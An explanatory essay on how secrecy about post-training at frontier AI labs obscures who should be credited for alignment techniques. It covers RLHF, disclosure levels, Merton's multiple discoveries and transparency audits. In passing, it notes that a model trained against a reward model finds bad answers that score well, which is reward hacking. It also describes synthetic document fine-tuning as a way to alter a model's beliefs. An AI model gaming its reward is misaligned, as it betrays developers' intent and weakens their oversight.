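# Secrecy about training methods at frontier AI labs and credit for alignment techniques

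## How alignment training works and what labs stopped publishing

A developer first trains a large language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. This stage is called pretraining. The resulting model only continues whatever text it receives, so it is not yet an assistant. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to make the model useful, safe and able to reason. Alignment here means the part of post-training meant to make the model act as its users and developers intend. In practice, it is hard to separate from the rest of post-training, since training a model not to invent facts also makes it a better product.

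The few companies that build the most capable AI models are usually called frontier labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, these labs have mostly not published full accounts of their post-training, though researchers inside and outside them have continued to publish individual alignment techniques. This raises the question of who should be credited with inventing the techniques that work at the largest scale, and whether anyone outside the labs can tell.

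### Three steps from text predictor to assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) showed how OpenAI turned GPT-3, its 2020 text predictor, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a few lines of code and asked what one of the lists was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options instead of answering. InstructGPT explained the list, though the researchers acknowledge that its explanation was not quite correct.

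OpenAI's researchers began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training a model to imitate example responses. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example responses to prompts, the instructions a user might type. Some prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors made up the rest. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on the responses to about 13,000 prompts.

Next the contractors compared answers. For each of some 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so this is a cheap way to collect comparisons. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt *x* and a response *y* and puts out a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). For a pair in which the contractor preferred response *y_w* to response *y_l*, training pushes down the quantity

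$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead. The gap between the two scores ends up standing for the log odds that a person would prefer one response to the other.

Reinforcement learning came last. The fine-tuned model received a customer's prompt and wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the model towards responses that score higher. What PPO maximised was not quite the raw score:

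$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

π is the probability that a model gives to a response, so the second term penalizes the model for drifting away from the version produced by supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a model trained against it for long enough will find bad answers that score well. This training also made the model worse at some standard language tests, so the researchers mixed in ordinary pretraining text during it. In the last two steps, a reward model learns people's preferences between answers, and the language model trains to score well on it. Together, these two steps are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

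The paper contains nearly everything another team would need to attempt the same thing. Ouyang and colleagues gave the size and source of each dataset, the test they used to choose contractors, long extracts from the contractors' instructions, screenshots of the labelling software, the learning rates and batch sizes, and the value of β (0.02). They reported that training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. They also shared lessons that people learn only by trying. For instance, a reward model as large as GPT-3 was unstable in training, so they used one with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) for every model size. The main things missing were the training prompts and rankings, which OpenAI did not release, though it did release samples of the models' outputs.

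Published comparisons matter even more than published settings for assigning credit. An ablation repeats a training run without one component to measure what that component contributes, and the InstructGPT paper includes several comparisons of this kind. People preferred the full model's answers to those of the model with supervised fine-tuning alone about 73 percent of the time, which shows roughly how much reinforcement learning added. Mixing in pretraining text hardly changed people's preferences but reversed much of the drop in scores on standard tests. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks built by outsiders, and people preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78 and 79 percent of the time, respectively.

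The paper also clearly credits earlier work. Ouyang and colleagues called their work a direct application of RLHF, which Paul Christiano and others had developed in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, and they took their procedure from two earlier papers that had applied it to text. They described their own contribution as having "validated alignment techniques from research in the real world". Christiano was also a co-author, so the technique's inventors and users overlapped in this case, but a reader with no contacts at OpenAI could still work out who had done what.

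### GPT-4 and the case for secrecy

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without a paper of this kind. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI did report that the data differed from InstructGPT's. It had added conversations to the InstructGPT dataset in which people wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) went much further in this direction. OpenAI confirmed that it had fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF, but wrote that the report "contains no further details about the architecture", hardware, computation, dataset construction or training method. It gave two reasons, the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. It also promised further details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh those two considerations against the scientific value of transparency. The report credits staff in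 detail, with a long list by role that includes the person who led work on the reward model, but it gives readers no way to connect the names to techniques and results.

Competition was the stronger of the two reasons at the time. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, a Verge article from the week of the release, that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to develop and that many other companies wanted to do the same thing. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change once the models could do serious harm. A month later, in a clip from Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he granted that openness keeps power from concentrating among those who build AI, but he still thought it would be irresponsible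 to open-source powerful future models.

Critics suspected another motive, and Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, raised the possibility of legal liability, since training data scraped from the internet may include copyrighted work. When Vincent asked Sutskever about this, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. Even if copyright was a motive, it mostly concerns pretraining data, so it would explain little about why a lab hides its reward models.

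The safety argument for secrecy is also weaker for post-training than for the other methods labs withhold. Withholding the means to build a dangerous model may protect people, but it is harder to see who benefits from withholding the means to make a model refuse dangerous requests. The commercial argument fits post-training very well. In the InstructGPT experiments, people preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A technique worth more to customers than a hundredfold increase in size is a trade secret by any ordinary standard, whatever its value for safety. The data is also expensive. In 2024, the post-training researcher Nathan Lambert estimated in his newsletter Interconnects, from published figures and rumours, that Meta had spent $10–20 million or more on preference data for one of its Llama models.

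Outside researchers objected mainly that they could not fix a model they could not examine. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, asked how ethical researchers were supposed to suggest solutions when the model went wrong. Sutskever agreed with Vincent that there was merit in having more people study the models, and OpenAI had given some academic institutions access to its systems for this reason. But access to a model does not reveal how it was trained. A researcher can measure how often GPT-4 refuses a request without learning which part of the training made it refuse.

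Labs still publish safety methods, and OpenAI explained why well before GPT-4. Its 2018 charter predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing but make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. The reasoning is that everyone gains if a rival's model is safer, and rivals can only use methods they know about. Ouyang and colleagues made the related point that developers may not adopt an alignment technique that makes their models much less capable, so it is good news when a technique reduces capability only slightly. Publishing presumably also helps with reputation and hiring. None of these reasons requires a lab to disclose whether, or how heavily, its flagship model depends on a method, which anyone assigning credit would want to know.

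### Four levels of disclosure

"Open" and "closed" are too crude for what follows. Developers disclose their training at four levels:

1. They name a technique. The statement in the GPT-4 report that OpenAI fine-tuned the model with RLHF is an example.
2. They describe the method, so that a reader understands how it works. OpenAI did this in the same report for its rule-based reward models. A copy of GPT-4 reads a prompt, a response and a rubric written by people, and sorts the response into a category such as "refusal in the desired style" or "disallowed content". The model in training then earns a reward for refusing harmful requests and, on harmless ones, for not refusing.
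3. They give the recipe, which is the full account of a training run: stages, order, data, rewards, settings and the share of each. InstructGPT comes close enough to count.
4. They release the data and code as well, so that others can rerun the training and change it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, did so with Tülu 3 in November 2024.

Lambert helped build Tülu 3. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 conversation with a former Ai2 colleague, he contrasted such "fully open" work with industry's "partially open" reports. He also said that even a fully detailed recipe is hard to modify and study. Companies ask him for advice on their post-training, and he finds he has little to offer unless he spends twenty hours a week on the details.

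A bare name reveals far less than that, partly because one name covers very different procedures. InstructGPT used PPO to train against a single reward model. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and trained over several rounds. For Llama 3, in 2024, it ran six rounds without online reinforcement learning (training on answers that the model writes and has scored as it goes), and used the reward model only to filter candidate answers. Lambert treats all of this as the history of RLHF, as most people in the field would, so someone who reads that a lab "uses RLHF" does not know which of these procedures it uses.

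In his 2024 post on Interconnects, Lambert argued against fixating on the choice of algorithm, which teams often make for simplicity, and said that filtering the data is the most important part of training. Most industry papers pass over data. If he is right, a famous, cited algorithm may contribute less to the model than the months an unnamed team spent sorting examples. The stages of training also interact. According to Lambert, Apple's researchers found that the model that did best after supervised fine-tuning did not lead to the best model after RLHF. A component can therefore look good alone and add nothing to the finished model, or the reverse.

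Outside readers of the GPT-4 report cannot tell how much each safety measure contributed. OpenAI stated that its measures had cut the model's tendency to answer requests for disallowed content by 82 percent compared with GPT-3.5. These included the rule-based reward models, extra safety prompts, further examples for supervised fine-tuning and data from more than 50 outside experts. OpenAI did compare the model before and after post-training as a whole. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, but post-training brought a large improvement on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Whether RLHF mattered for GPT-4 therefore depends on the test. OpenAI called the rule-based reward models "related to" work by Glaese and colleagues and by Perez and colleagues, which could mean that it borrowed from them or only that it noticed the resemblance.

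### Terms for techniques and for credit

Several other techniques will come up repeatedly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or online reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues proposed it in 2023, according to the summary in *InstructionCP* (2024), and open recipes adopted it widely before many dropped it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the answer is right, which works for mathematics and code. The Tülu 3 team coined the acronym. In Constitutional AI, from Anthropic, a model judges and revises answers using written principles, which replaces part of the human feedback. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) further trains a model on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text, to change what it believes or expects. In inoculation prompting, the developer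 asks for an unwanted behaviour in the training prompt so that the model does not adopt it as a general habit.

The remaining terms concern credit. An outside inventor is a researcher who developed a technique while not employed by the frontier lab that uses it. People move between labs, universities and nonprofits, and labs fund outside work, so the degree of the inventor's connection to the lab has to be specified in each case. Christiano had left OpenAI for a nonprofit by the time the InstructGPT paper appeared, but he counts as an insider here because he did the work as an employee. Validation at scale means showing that a technique works in training a frontier model, which is a separate achievement from inventing it and often much more expensive.

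Secrecy can hide three situations. In unreported use, a lab uses an outside technique without saying so. In presumed use, observers believe a lab relies on a published technique that it doesn't use or that matters little there. In unpublished earlier invention, a lab had a technique before outsiders published it but kept it private, so the people everyone cites were the second to invent it.

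## How secrecy can distort credit in either direction

At least three groups could claim credit for RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to two 2011 papers, which independently proposed inferring an agent's goal from comparisons between behaviours instead of from numerical rewards. When Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots this way in 2017, they used the field's existing name for it, preference-based reinforcement learning. Researchers nonetheless often cite their paper as the founding work on RLHF, a name that came into use a few years later. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues showed that the method could turn GPT-3 into an assistant.

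Credit for a technique can be for first invention, independent reinvention or validation at scale. First invention means having the technique before anyone else. Independent reinvention means arriving at it without learning it from the first inventor, whether in the same month or ten years later. OpenAI's achievement with InstructGPT was validation at scale. Someone who says that outsiders invented a lab's safety methods and someone who says that the lab did the real work may both be right, because they are crediting different achievements.

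An outsider can prove when they invented a technique by publishing it. But only the lab can show that the technique worked in its flagship model or know whether its own staff thought of it earlier.

### Why several people invent the same technique

The sociologist Robert Merton called discoveries that several scientists make independently "multiples". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that history records thousands of them, some nearly simultaneous and others years apart. He thought a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are working on the problem. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had already listed about 150 cases in 1922, and Merton found that people had been rediscovering the same idea for centuries.

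In 1961, Merton had gone further and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that seem to have a single author. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about Merton's work, includes his example of Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist. Many of Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown after he died, and other people made them again.

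Post-training seems to meet Merton's conditions well. Researchers at different labs read the same papers, run into the same failures and often studied under the same professors, so it is unsurprising that two groups published inoculation prompting in the same month. Still, Merton was careful about the word "inevitable". Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others tried and failed. Alignment gives another reason for doubt, since some problems may appear only in models that outsiders cannot afford to train.

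He also observed that scientists keep quiet early in a project for fear that someone else will reach the result first. Most of them meant to publish eventually. If a lab never publishes its solution, other researchers don't know the problem has been solved and keep working on it. Secrecy should therefore produce more multiples, and it also hides them.

Merton thought a second inventor still contributes to science, because a discovery does nothing for science until other scientists notice it, and a second discovery makes that more likely. It also helps to confirm the first. An outsider who publishes a technique that a lab had kept secret therefore still contributes by letting other researchers learn of it.

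In a later essay, *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton observed that scientists, paradoxically, make an idea their own by giving it away. By this standard, a company that keeps a technique private has chosen commercial advantage as its reward and has little reason to complain when outsiders get the credit. That seems fair to the company, but it is less fair to the employee who had the idea first. The employee may never have agreed with the decision and may be bound by a confidentiality agreement.

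### Who counts as outside

In the simplest case, an outside inventor has no tie to the lab. The lab did not fund or help with the work, and its staff learned of the technique by reading about it.

Fellows are a harder case. Some labs pay researchers, often early in their careers, to spend several months on a safety project with a staff mentor. Fellows are not employees, so their techniques count as outside inventions here. But the lab provided the money and probably the computing power, and the mentor may have suggested the project.

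Academics also write papers with co-authors at labs, and it is then difficult to separate their contributions, even with full access to the authors. The better-known party tends to get more of the credit, which Merton called the Matthew effect. He gave the example of two geneticists, Richard Lewontin and Jack Hubby, who published a pair of joint papers back to back. Hubby was senior author of the paper on the method, which received about 310 citations, and Lewontin was senior author of the paper that applied it, which received about 525. The two men blamed Lewontin's greater fame for the gap, though the papers' different content may explain part of it. A professor who works with a famous lab runs the same risk, because people may start to call the result the lab's technique.

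Finally, an inventor may publish a technique as an outsider, then join a lab before the lab validates it at scale. Many researchers are outsiders for only part of their careers. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70 percent of new doctoral graduates in the field go straight into industry, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that academics constantly move to corporate labs and back.

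Affiliations on a paper don't show all of these ties. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) instead examined the funding acknowledgments in about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. Industry had funded about 10 percent of those published between 2018 and 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas treat such figures as a lower bound because they include only funding that authors acknowledged.

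The share of techniques credited to outsiders can depend heavily on how "outsider" is defined. In an invented example, a lab discloses six techniques, two of its own and one from each of the four kinds of outsider above. Outsiders then account for 67 percent of the techniques on the loosest definition and 17 percent on the strictest.

### How each error arises

Suppose a university team publishes a way to stop models from flattering their users. An engineer at a lab reads the paper, tries the method on a small model and finds that it works. The lab adds it to the next training run, with some changes and perhaps a new internal name. When the model comes out, the lab reports that flattery has fallen but doesn't explain why. Readers credit the lab, and the university team never learns that millions of people are using a model trained with its method. Such unreported use gives outsiders too little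 credit. It can happen without bad faith. After a few training runs the engineers may have forgotten where the idea came from, and even in open science, people stop citing ideas that everyone uses, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation".

Now suppose that the lab tried the method, found that it did nothing for a large model and solved the problem another way, which it kept secret. People who write surveys and courses on how labs train their models can describe only what they can read, so they describe the university's published method, and later writers repeat them. The lab's staff could correct the mistake, but ruling out one method would give competitors a hint about the real one. This is presumed use, and it gives outsiders too much credit. In a milder and probably more common version, the lab uses the method in some minor stage and observers mistake it for the main ingredient.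 Observers could easily make this mistake about DPO because so many open developers adopted it.

Suppose a lab's engineers work out a method a year before a university team but tell nobody, and everyone cites the team's paper when it comes out. The team then gets too much credit for being first and for contributing to the lab's model, which would have been the same without its work. It still deserves credit for what everyone else learned from the paper. If the lab later claims to have been first, readers have good reason to be sceptical unless it can produce dated records. Such a claim can be true, as British government cryptographers did turn out to have devised public-key encryption before the academics who became famous for it. OpenAI staff made a similar claim about the o1 model after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for R1.

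These errors are hard to correct because all three histories leave the same public evidence: a published paper and a model that flatters people less.

### What unequal secrecy does to the count

The errors would matter less if they cancelled out. For techniques that labs really use, this depends on how readily labs disclose other people's techniques compared with their own. Let *t* be the share of techniques in use that came from outside. Let *a* be the probability that a lab discloses an outside technique it uses, and *b* the probability that it discloses one of its own. Of *N* techniques in use, the public then hears on average about *taN* from outside and (1 − *t*)*bN* from inside. The share that appears to come from outside is therefore

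$$\frac{ta}{ta + (1-t)b}$$

All the numbers in the rest of this discussion are illustrative, since nobody outside the labs knows the real ones. Suppose that 30 percent of the techniques in use came from outside:

| Labs disclose outside techniques (*a*) | Labs disclose their own (*b*) | Apparent outside share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 56% |
| 20% | 60% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 40% | 30% |
| 4% | 4% | 30% |

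In the first row outsiders seem to have supplied most of the techniques, and in the second hardly any, although the truth is the same in both. The last row may be more surprising. A lab that hides 96 percent of everything gives a correct picture on average, as long as it hides both kinds equally. Writing the formula in terms of odds makes the reason clearer:

$$\frac{\text{apparent share}}{1 - \text{apparent share}} = \frac{t}{1-t} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

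Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters. Secrecy alone does not bias the share, but unequal secrecy does.

"On average" matters here because secrecy leaves few techniques to count. Suppose a lab uses 20 techniques, 6 of them from outside, and discloses 6 at random. The chance that none of the disclosed techniques came from outside is about 8 percent, and the chance that at least half did is about 23 percent. So even an impartial lab could easily give the wrong impression of how much of its work came from outside.

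Without assumptions about *a* and *b*, the disclosures only set bounds on the share of techniques that came from outside. If a lab uses 20 techniques and discloses 6, of which 4 came from outside, the apparent outside share is 67 percent. The true share could be anywhere from 20 percent (4 out of 20), if the lab invented all 14 undisclosed techniques, to 90 percent (18 out of 20), if it took them all from outsiders. The gap between these bounds is 70 percentage points, which equals the proportion of techniques the lab keeps secret. Narrowing it requires either more disclosure or assumptions about the lab's disclosure habits.

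Such assumptions help a good deal if they are right. If the lab discloses outside techniques three times as readily as its own, the true share in this example is 40 percent. If it discloses its own twice as readily as outside ones, the true share is 80 percent.

The error grows if observers also wrongly presume that the lab uses three outside techniques. They now count 7 outside techniques out of 9, and the apparent share rises from 67 to 78 percent. Their lower bound is also too high. Because they believe that at least 7 of the 20 techniques are from outside, they rule out any share below 35 percent, when the true share could be as low as 20 percent.

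A technique credited to outsiders counts as the lab's if the lab invented it earlier without publishing it. If the lab privately invented one of the four techniques credited to outsiders before they did, outsiders were first with only 3 of the 6 disclosed techniques, or 50 percent.

### Which kind labs are likelier to disclose

Labs have a commercial reason to make *a* larger than *b*. A lab reveals little by citing someone else's paper, since competitors can already read it, but describing its own technique tells them something new.

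Some evidence suggests that companies are publishing less of what they know. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, and found that the share with an industry author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Industry papers have also become more thorough, and since 2018 they have tended to document their methods better than academic papers, although there was no systematic difference over the whole period. One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that companies now publish material that no longer gives them an edge, or that serves their strategy or reputation. This would explain why companies publish less and document it better, but it is a guess, because the researchers had no access to unpublished work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* also reports some evidence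 that published research fell between 2023 and 2024, particularly steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly because the company was holding work back for competitive reasons.

Reputation can push the other way, because a lab impresses customers and recruits much more by announcing its own safety technique than by announcing that it used somebody else's. Lawyers may also prefer not to name outside techniques, since doing so could raise questions about patents or about the licence on any accompanying data or code.

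People in industry may also pay less attention to academics. London Business School describes a study in which its researcher Michaël Bikard identified 39 discoveries that an industry team and an academic team had both made. The two papers on each discovery should be about equally useful, but inventors were 23 percent less likely to cite the academic one. The study covered inventors in general, not AI labs, and it suggests neglect rather than concealment. But if lab staff have the same habit, they will credit another company for a technique that a university team also found. Gnewuch and Ruas found a similar but small tendency within AI. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers about 2 percent more often than papers with other funding did. Their data end in 2022, before GPT-4.

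Whether secrecy gives labs too much credit or too little probably depends on what one counts as disclosure. Readers can look up the paper and learn how a technique works if a lab names one from outside, but they learn almost nothing if it names one of its own. A lab that wants both prestige and secrecy can therefore give its own techniques memorable names and leave out the details. Someone who counts every named technique may find many from inside the labs, while someone who counts only techniques that others could copy will probably find that most came from outside.

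Outsiders cannot settle this by calculating *a* and *b* directly, because they would need to know how many techniques a lab has of its own to work out what fraction it discloses.

### What a count of techniques leaves out

Even a perfect count would give a minor adjustment the same weight as a breakthrough. Suppose each of the four outside techniques in the example above cuts a model's harmful answers by one percentage point, and each of the lab's two disclosed techniques cuts them by eight. Outsiders then supplied 67 percent of the disclosed techniques but only 20 percent of the improvement.

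Labs also have the most reason to hide the techniques that work best. If they do, the disclosed techniques are the less important ones, and the count is weak evidence of who made the model safe, even when *a* equals *b*. Outsiders will get too much credit if the lab developed the best techniques itself, and too little if it borrowed them from outside.

The count also depends on what people treat as a single technique. Some may count RLHF once, while others count the reward model, the PPO algorithm and the penalty for drifting too far from the original model separately. If a lab makes five small changes to an outsider's method, the result could count as one outside technique, or as one outside technique plus five of the lab's own.

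Measuring contributions solves only part of the problem, because contributions do not simply add up. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40 percent of dangerous requests. An outside technique alone cuts this to 10 percent, the lab's own technique alone also cuts it to 10, and the two together cut it to 8. Removing either one from the finished model makes it only 2 points worse, so the two ablations would account for only 4 points of a 32-point improvement. If credit instead follows the order of adoption, the first technique seems to deserve 30 points and the second 2.

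Game theorists' standard answer to this kind of problem is the Shapley value, which averages what each technique contributes over every possible order of adding them. Here it gives each technique 16 points. That is a reasonable way to share credit, but it requires training runs with every combination of techniques, and the number of combinations doubles with each technique added, passing a million at 20. A lab's managers would also ask a different question, which is how much a technique adds to what the lab already has. If the lab already had its own technique, it could truthfully report that the outside one added only 2 points, while a competitor with neither would have gained 30 from reading the same paper.

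## What developers' own documents reveal

The leading developers still publish a great deal about their models. In a technical report, a developer describes how it built a model and how well the model performs. In a system card, it focuses on the model's risks and the tests it ran before release. Since 2024 some companies have also written transparency reports, in which they answer a fixed list of questions from academics. Customers, regulators and rivals read all of these documents, so a company has good reasons not to lie in them. Its statements are therefore fairly strong evidence, although it also decides what to leave out.

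### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a scorecard that academics have run since 2023. (A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, that developers can adapt to many uses.) A company earns a point for each of 100 pieces of information, or indicators, that it makes public about its flagship model. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and methods used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies. Two researchers marked every indicator independently and agreed 89 percent of the time, and the companies could then dispute their marks.

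The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but much of the drop comes from changes in what the researchers measured and which companies they scored. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. The researchers also made several of the others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had aimed for in post-training.

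The list of companies changed too, and four newcomers scored between 14 and 32. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 points in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of about 6 points, compared with 17 overall. Of those nine, IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, gained 31 and 16 points, while the other seven lost an average of about 15.

Mistral fell furthest, from 55 to 18, followed by Meta (60 to 31) and OpenAI (49 to 35). Mistral's fall is the hardest to interpret. Anyone could download its flagship model in the 2024 edition, but its 2025 flagship was closed. Mistral also did not write its own report in 2025, so the researchers compiled one from public sources. This probably lowered its score, because on 59 percent of the indicators about how companies build their models, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points. According to *The Foundation Model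 Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), 74 percent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, but only 30 percent did in 2025.

Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports in both years, so their declines are more informative. Stanford University (2025) noted that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Google published one for Gemini 2.5, but so late that British lawmakers questioned whether the company was keeping its public commitments.

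### Training stages and objectives

Two of the indicators matter most for assigning credit. A company earns the point for "model stages" by disclosing every stage in the model's development, and the point for "model objectives" by explaining clearly what each stage trains the model to do or how it changes the model. Wan and colleagues kept their questions about training methods largely as they were in earlier editions, so these results can be compared over time more reliably than the overall score. About half of the companies disclosed their stages and objectives in 2025, fewer than before.

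Wan and colleagues name Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI at this point, in a sentence that could mean either that these companies disclosed the information or that they had stopped. Other figures in the paper settle the matter, and they also settle it for several other companies:

| Company | Total, 2024 | Total, 2025 | Stages and objectives, 2025 (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 0 |
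| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 0 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 0 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 0 |
| xAI | not scored | 14 | 0 |
| Midjourney | not scored | 14 | 0 |

IBM earned all 34 points for how it built its model, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Anthropic earned at most three, all for describing how it acquired its data. OpenAI outscored Anthropic on only two indicators, its rewards for reporting flaws and its policy on deleting users' data, so it must also have scored zero on stages and objectives, as Anthropic did. Meta lost its points for stages and objectives between 2024 and 2025. Given its total score, xAI can have earned only one point for how it built its model, which was for disclosing that it uses its own computing cluster.

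A zero here is striking because a company could probably earn both points with a few paragraphs that list pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF and explain what each one optimises. It would not have to publish settings, data or ablations. OpenAI disclosed far more than that about InstructGPT in 2022.

Even a full score would not establish who deserves credit, because none of the 100 indicators covers who invented a technique or how much it contributed compared with the others. A reader could study the disclosures that earned IBM 95 points without learning either.

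Anthropic and OpenAI do much better on safety measures, and are more willing to show that their safety training works than to describe it. Each earned four of the five points for mitigations, the steps a developer takes in post-training to reduce risks. Both list their mitigations and say which risks they are meant to reduce. Only they and IBM publish evidence of whether their mitigations work. But the indicator for this evidence does not require a company to test each mitigation separately, and no company released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests.

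### The reasons companies give

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* includes OpenAI's answers about o3, a model trained to reason before it responds. OpenAI earned one point on the first 29 indicators, which cover data and computing power, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. When the researchers asked what OpenAI used machine-written training data for, it answered "Not disclosed". They had supplied a sample answer in which a company uses one model to write training examples and another to write responses for people to choose between. A similar answer from OpenAI would have told readers whether o3 still learned from people's preferences.

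Anthropic discloses more about its sources. The Claude 4 system card, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists public web pages, data from third parties, work by paid contractors and data-labelling services, conversations from users who opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. The list shows that people helped produce Claude's training data, but not how much of each kind of data Anthropic used or what it did with these people's work.

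Companies have also become more open about withholding information. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic described the information for 27 of the 100 indicators as proprietary and said the company was withholding it "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 30 indicators, and in some cases gave specific reasons. It argued, for example, that details of its training data could help someone poison that data, and that figures for computing power, combined with the number of parameters and other facts, could let competitors work out its approach.

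Google's argument about combining facts is reasonable and could also apply to post-training. The name of one technique reveals little, but a rival that knew the stages, their order and the amount of data in each could avoid many failed experiments. An outsider would need the same information to judge credit. These statements also make it hard to believe that companies leave out their methods only through oversight.

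### What is missing from alignment documents

A company can lose points on the Index for reasons unrelated to alignment, such as not disclosing its water use. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examines only alignment. Ilias Chalkidis, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, read the papers, technical reports and system cards for six families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The documents cover about two dozen releases over three years, up to GPT-5 in August 2025.

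Chalkidis used ten questions to assess each model family's documents. The questions cover which goals the developer chose for the model, who chose them, and what happens when the goals conflict. They also cover how the developer recruited the people who compare responses, how it selected prompts, how much preference data it collected, whether it filtered the data, and how it used the data in training. He graded the answers from 0, for no information, to 4, for information that meets open-science standards.

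Most of the detail came from papers published in 2022 and 2023. For InstructGPT, he could answer nearly every question. For GPT-4, he found a brief description of how people ranked responses and a statement that OpenAI had collected more comparisons, but nothing on how it recruited those people, chose the prompts or prioritized its goals. Only three of the six model families, GPT, Claude and Llama, ever had detailed documentation, and for all three it later shrank or stopped. Google's documents did not state how much preference data it used for Gemini or how it filtered that data.

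Data filtering was poorly documented everywhere. This is a serious gap if Lambert is right that filtering matters more than the choice of algorithm.

Chalkidis also found that most recent documents, including those for GPT-5 and Claude 4, do not explain how the company uses preference data from people, or even whether it uses any. The last point is slightly too strong for Claude, since he notes elsewhere that Anthropic has people select preferred responses for training. But Anthropic does not disclose how much of this data it uses or how it combines the data with judgments made by a model.

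The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, raised the same problem in a note comparing developers' published rules for their models. Anthropic has stated that it trains Claude with techniques including human feedback, Constitutional AI and training for selected character traits. The institute pointed out that combining several techniques makes the effect of any one of them unclear. Many people think of Claude as the model made with Constitutional AI. Anthropic's documents confirm that it used the technique but do not show whether Claude would behave much worse without it.

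Published rules for a model's behaviour help readers only a little in judging which training techniques deserve credit. According to the institute, OpenAI's Model Spec runs to about 28,000 words and guides the people who produce preference data. OpenAI also teaches its reasoning models to read and think about the rules before they answer, which it calls deliberative alignment. OpenAI thus describes the method as well as naming it, and the institute found no comparably detailed specification from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. But the Model Spec mainly sets out how a model should behave, and even if the model behaves that way, readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from human feedback and how much from deliberative alignment.

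Chalkidis's audit is a single-author working paper. Chalkidis did the grading alone, and the paper contains small errors, such as dating GPT-4 to November 2023 instead of March. The overall pattern is much too large to depend on such errors, and it agrees with the Index's findings on training stages and objectives.

The reason for the pattern is less certain. Chalkidis thinks secrecy may play a part, but he gives more weight to three other explanations. Developers have turned their attention to reasoning, images and tool use. They may have had nothing fundamentally new to report about human feedback. And they increasingly use feedback and training data from models instead of people.

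Who deserves credit depends on which explanation is right. If labs still do roughly what they described in 2022, with more data, the old papers remain a good guide to whose techniques matter. If model-written feedback has replaced most human feedback, anyone who relies on those papers will credit the wrong people.

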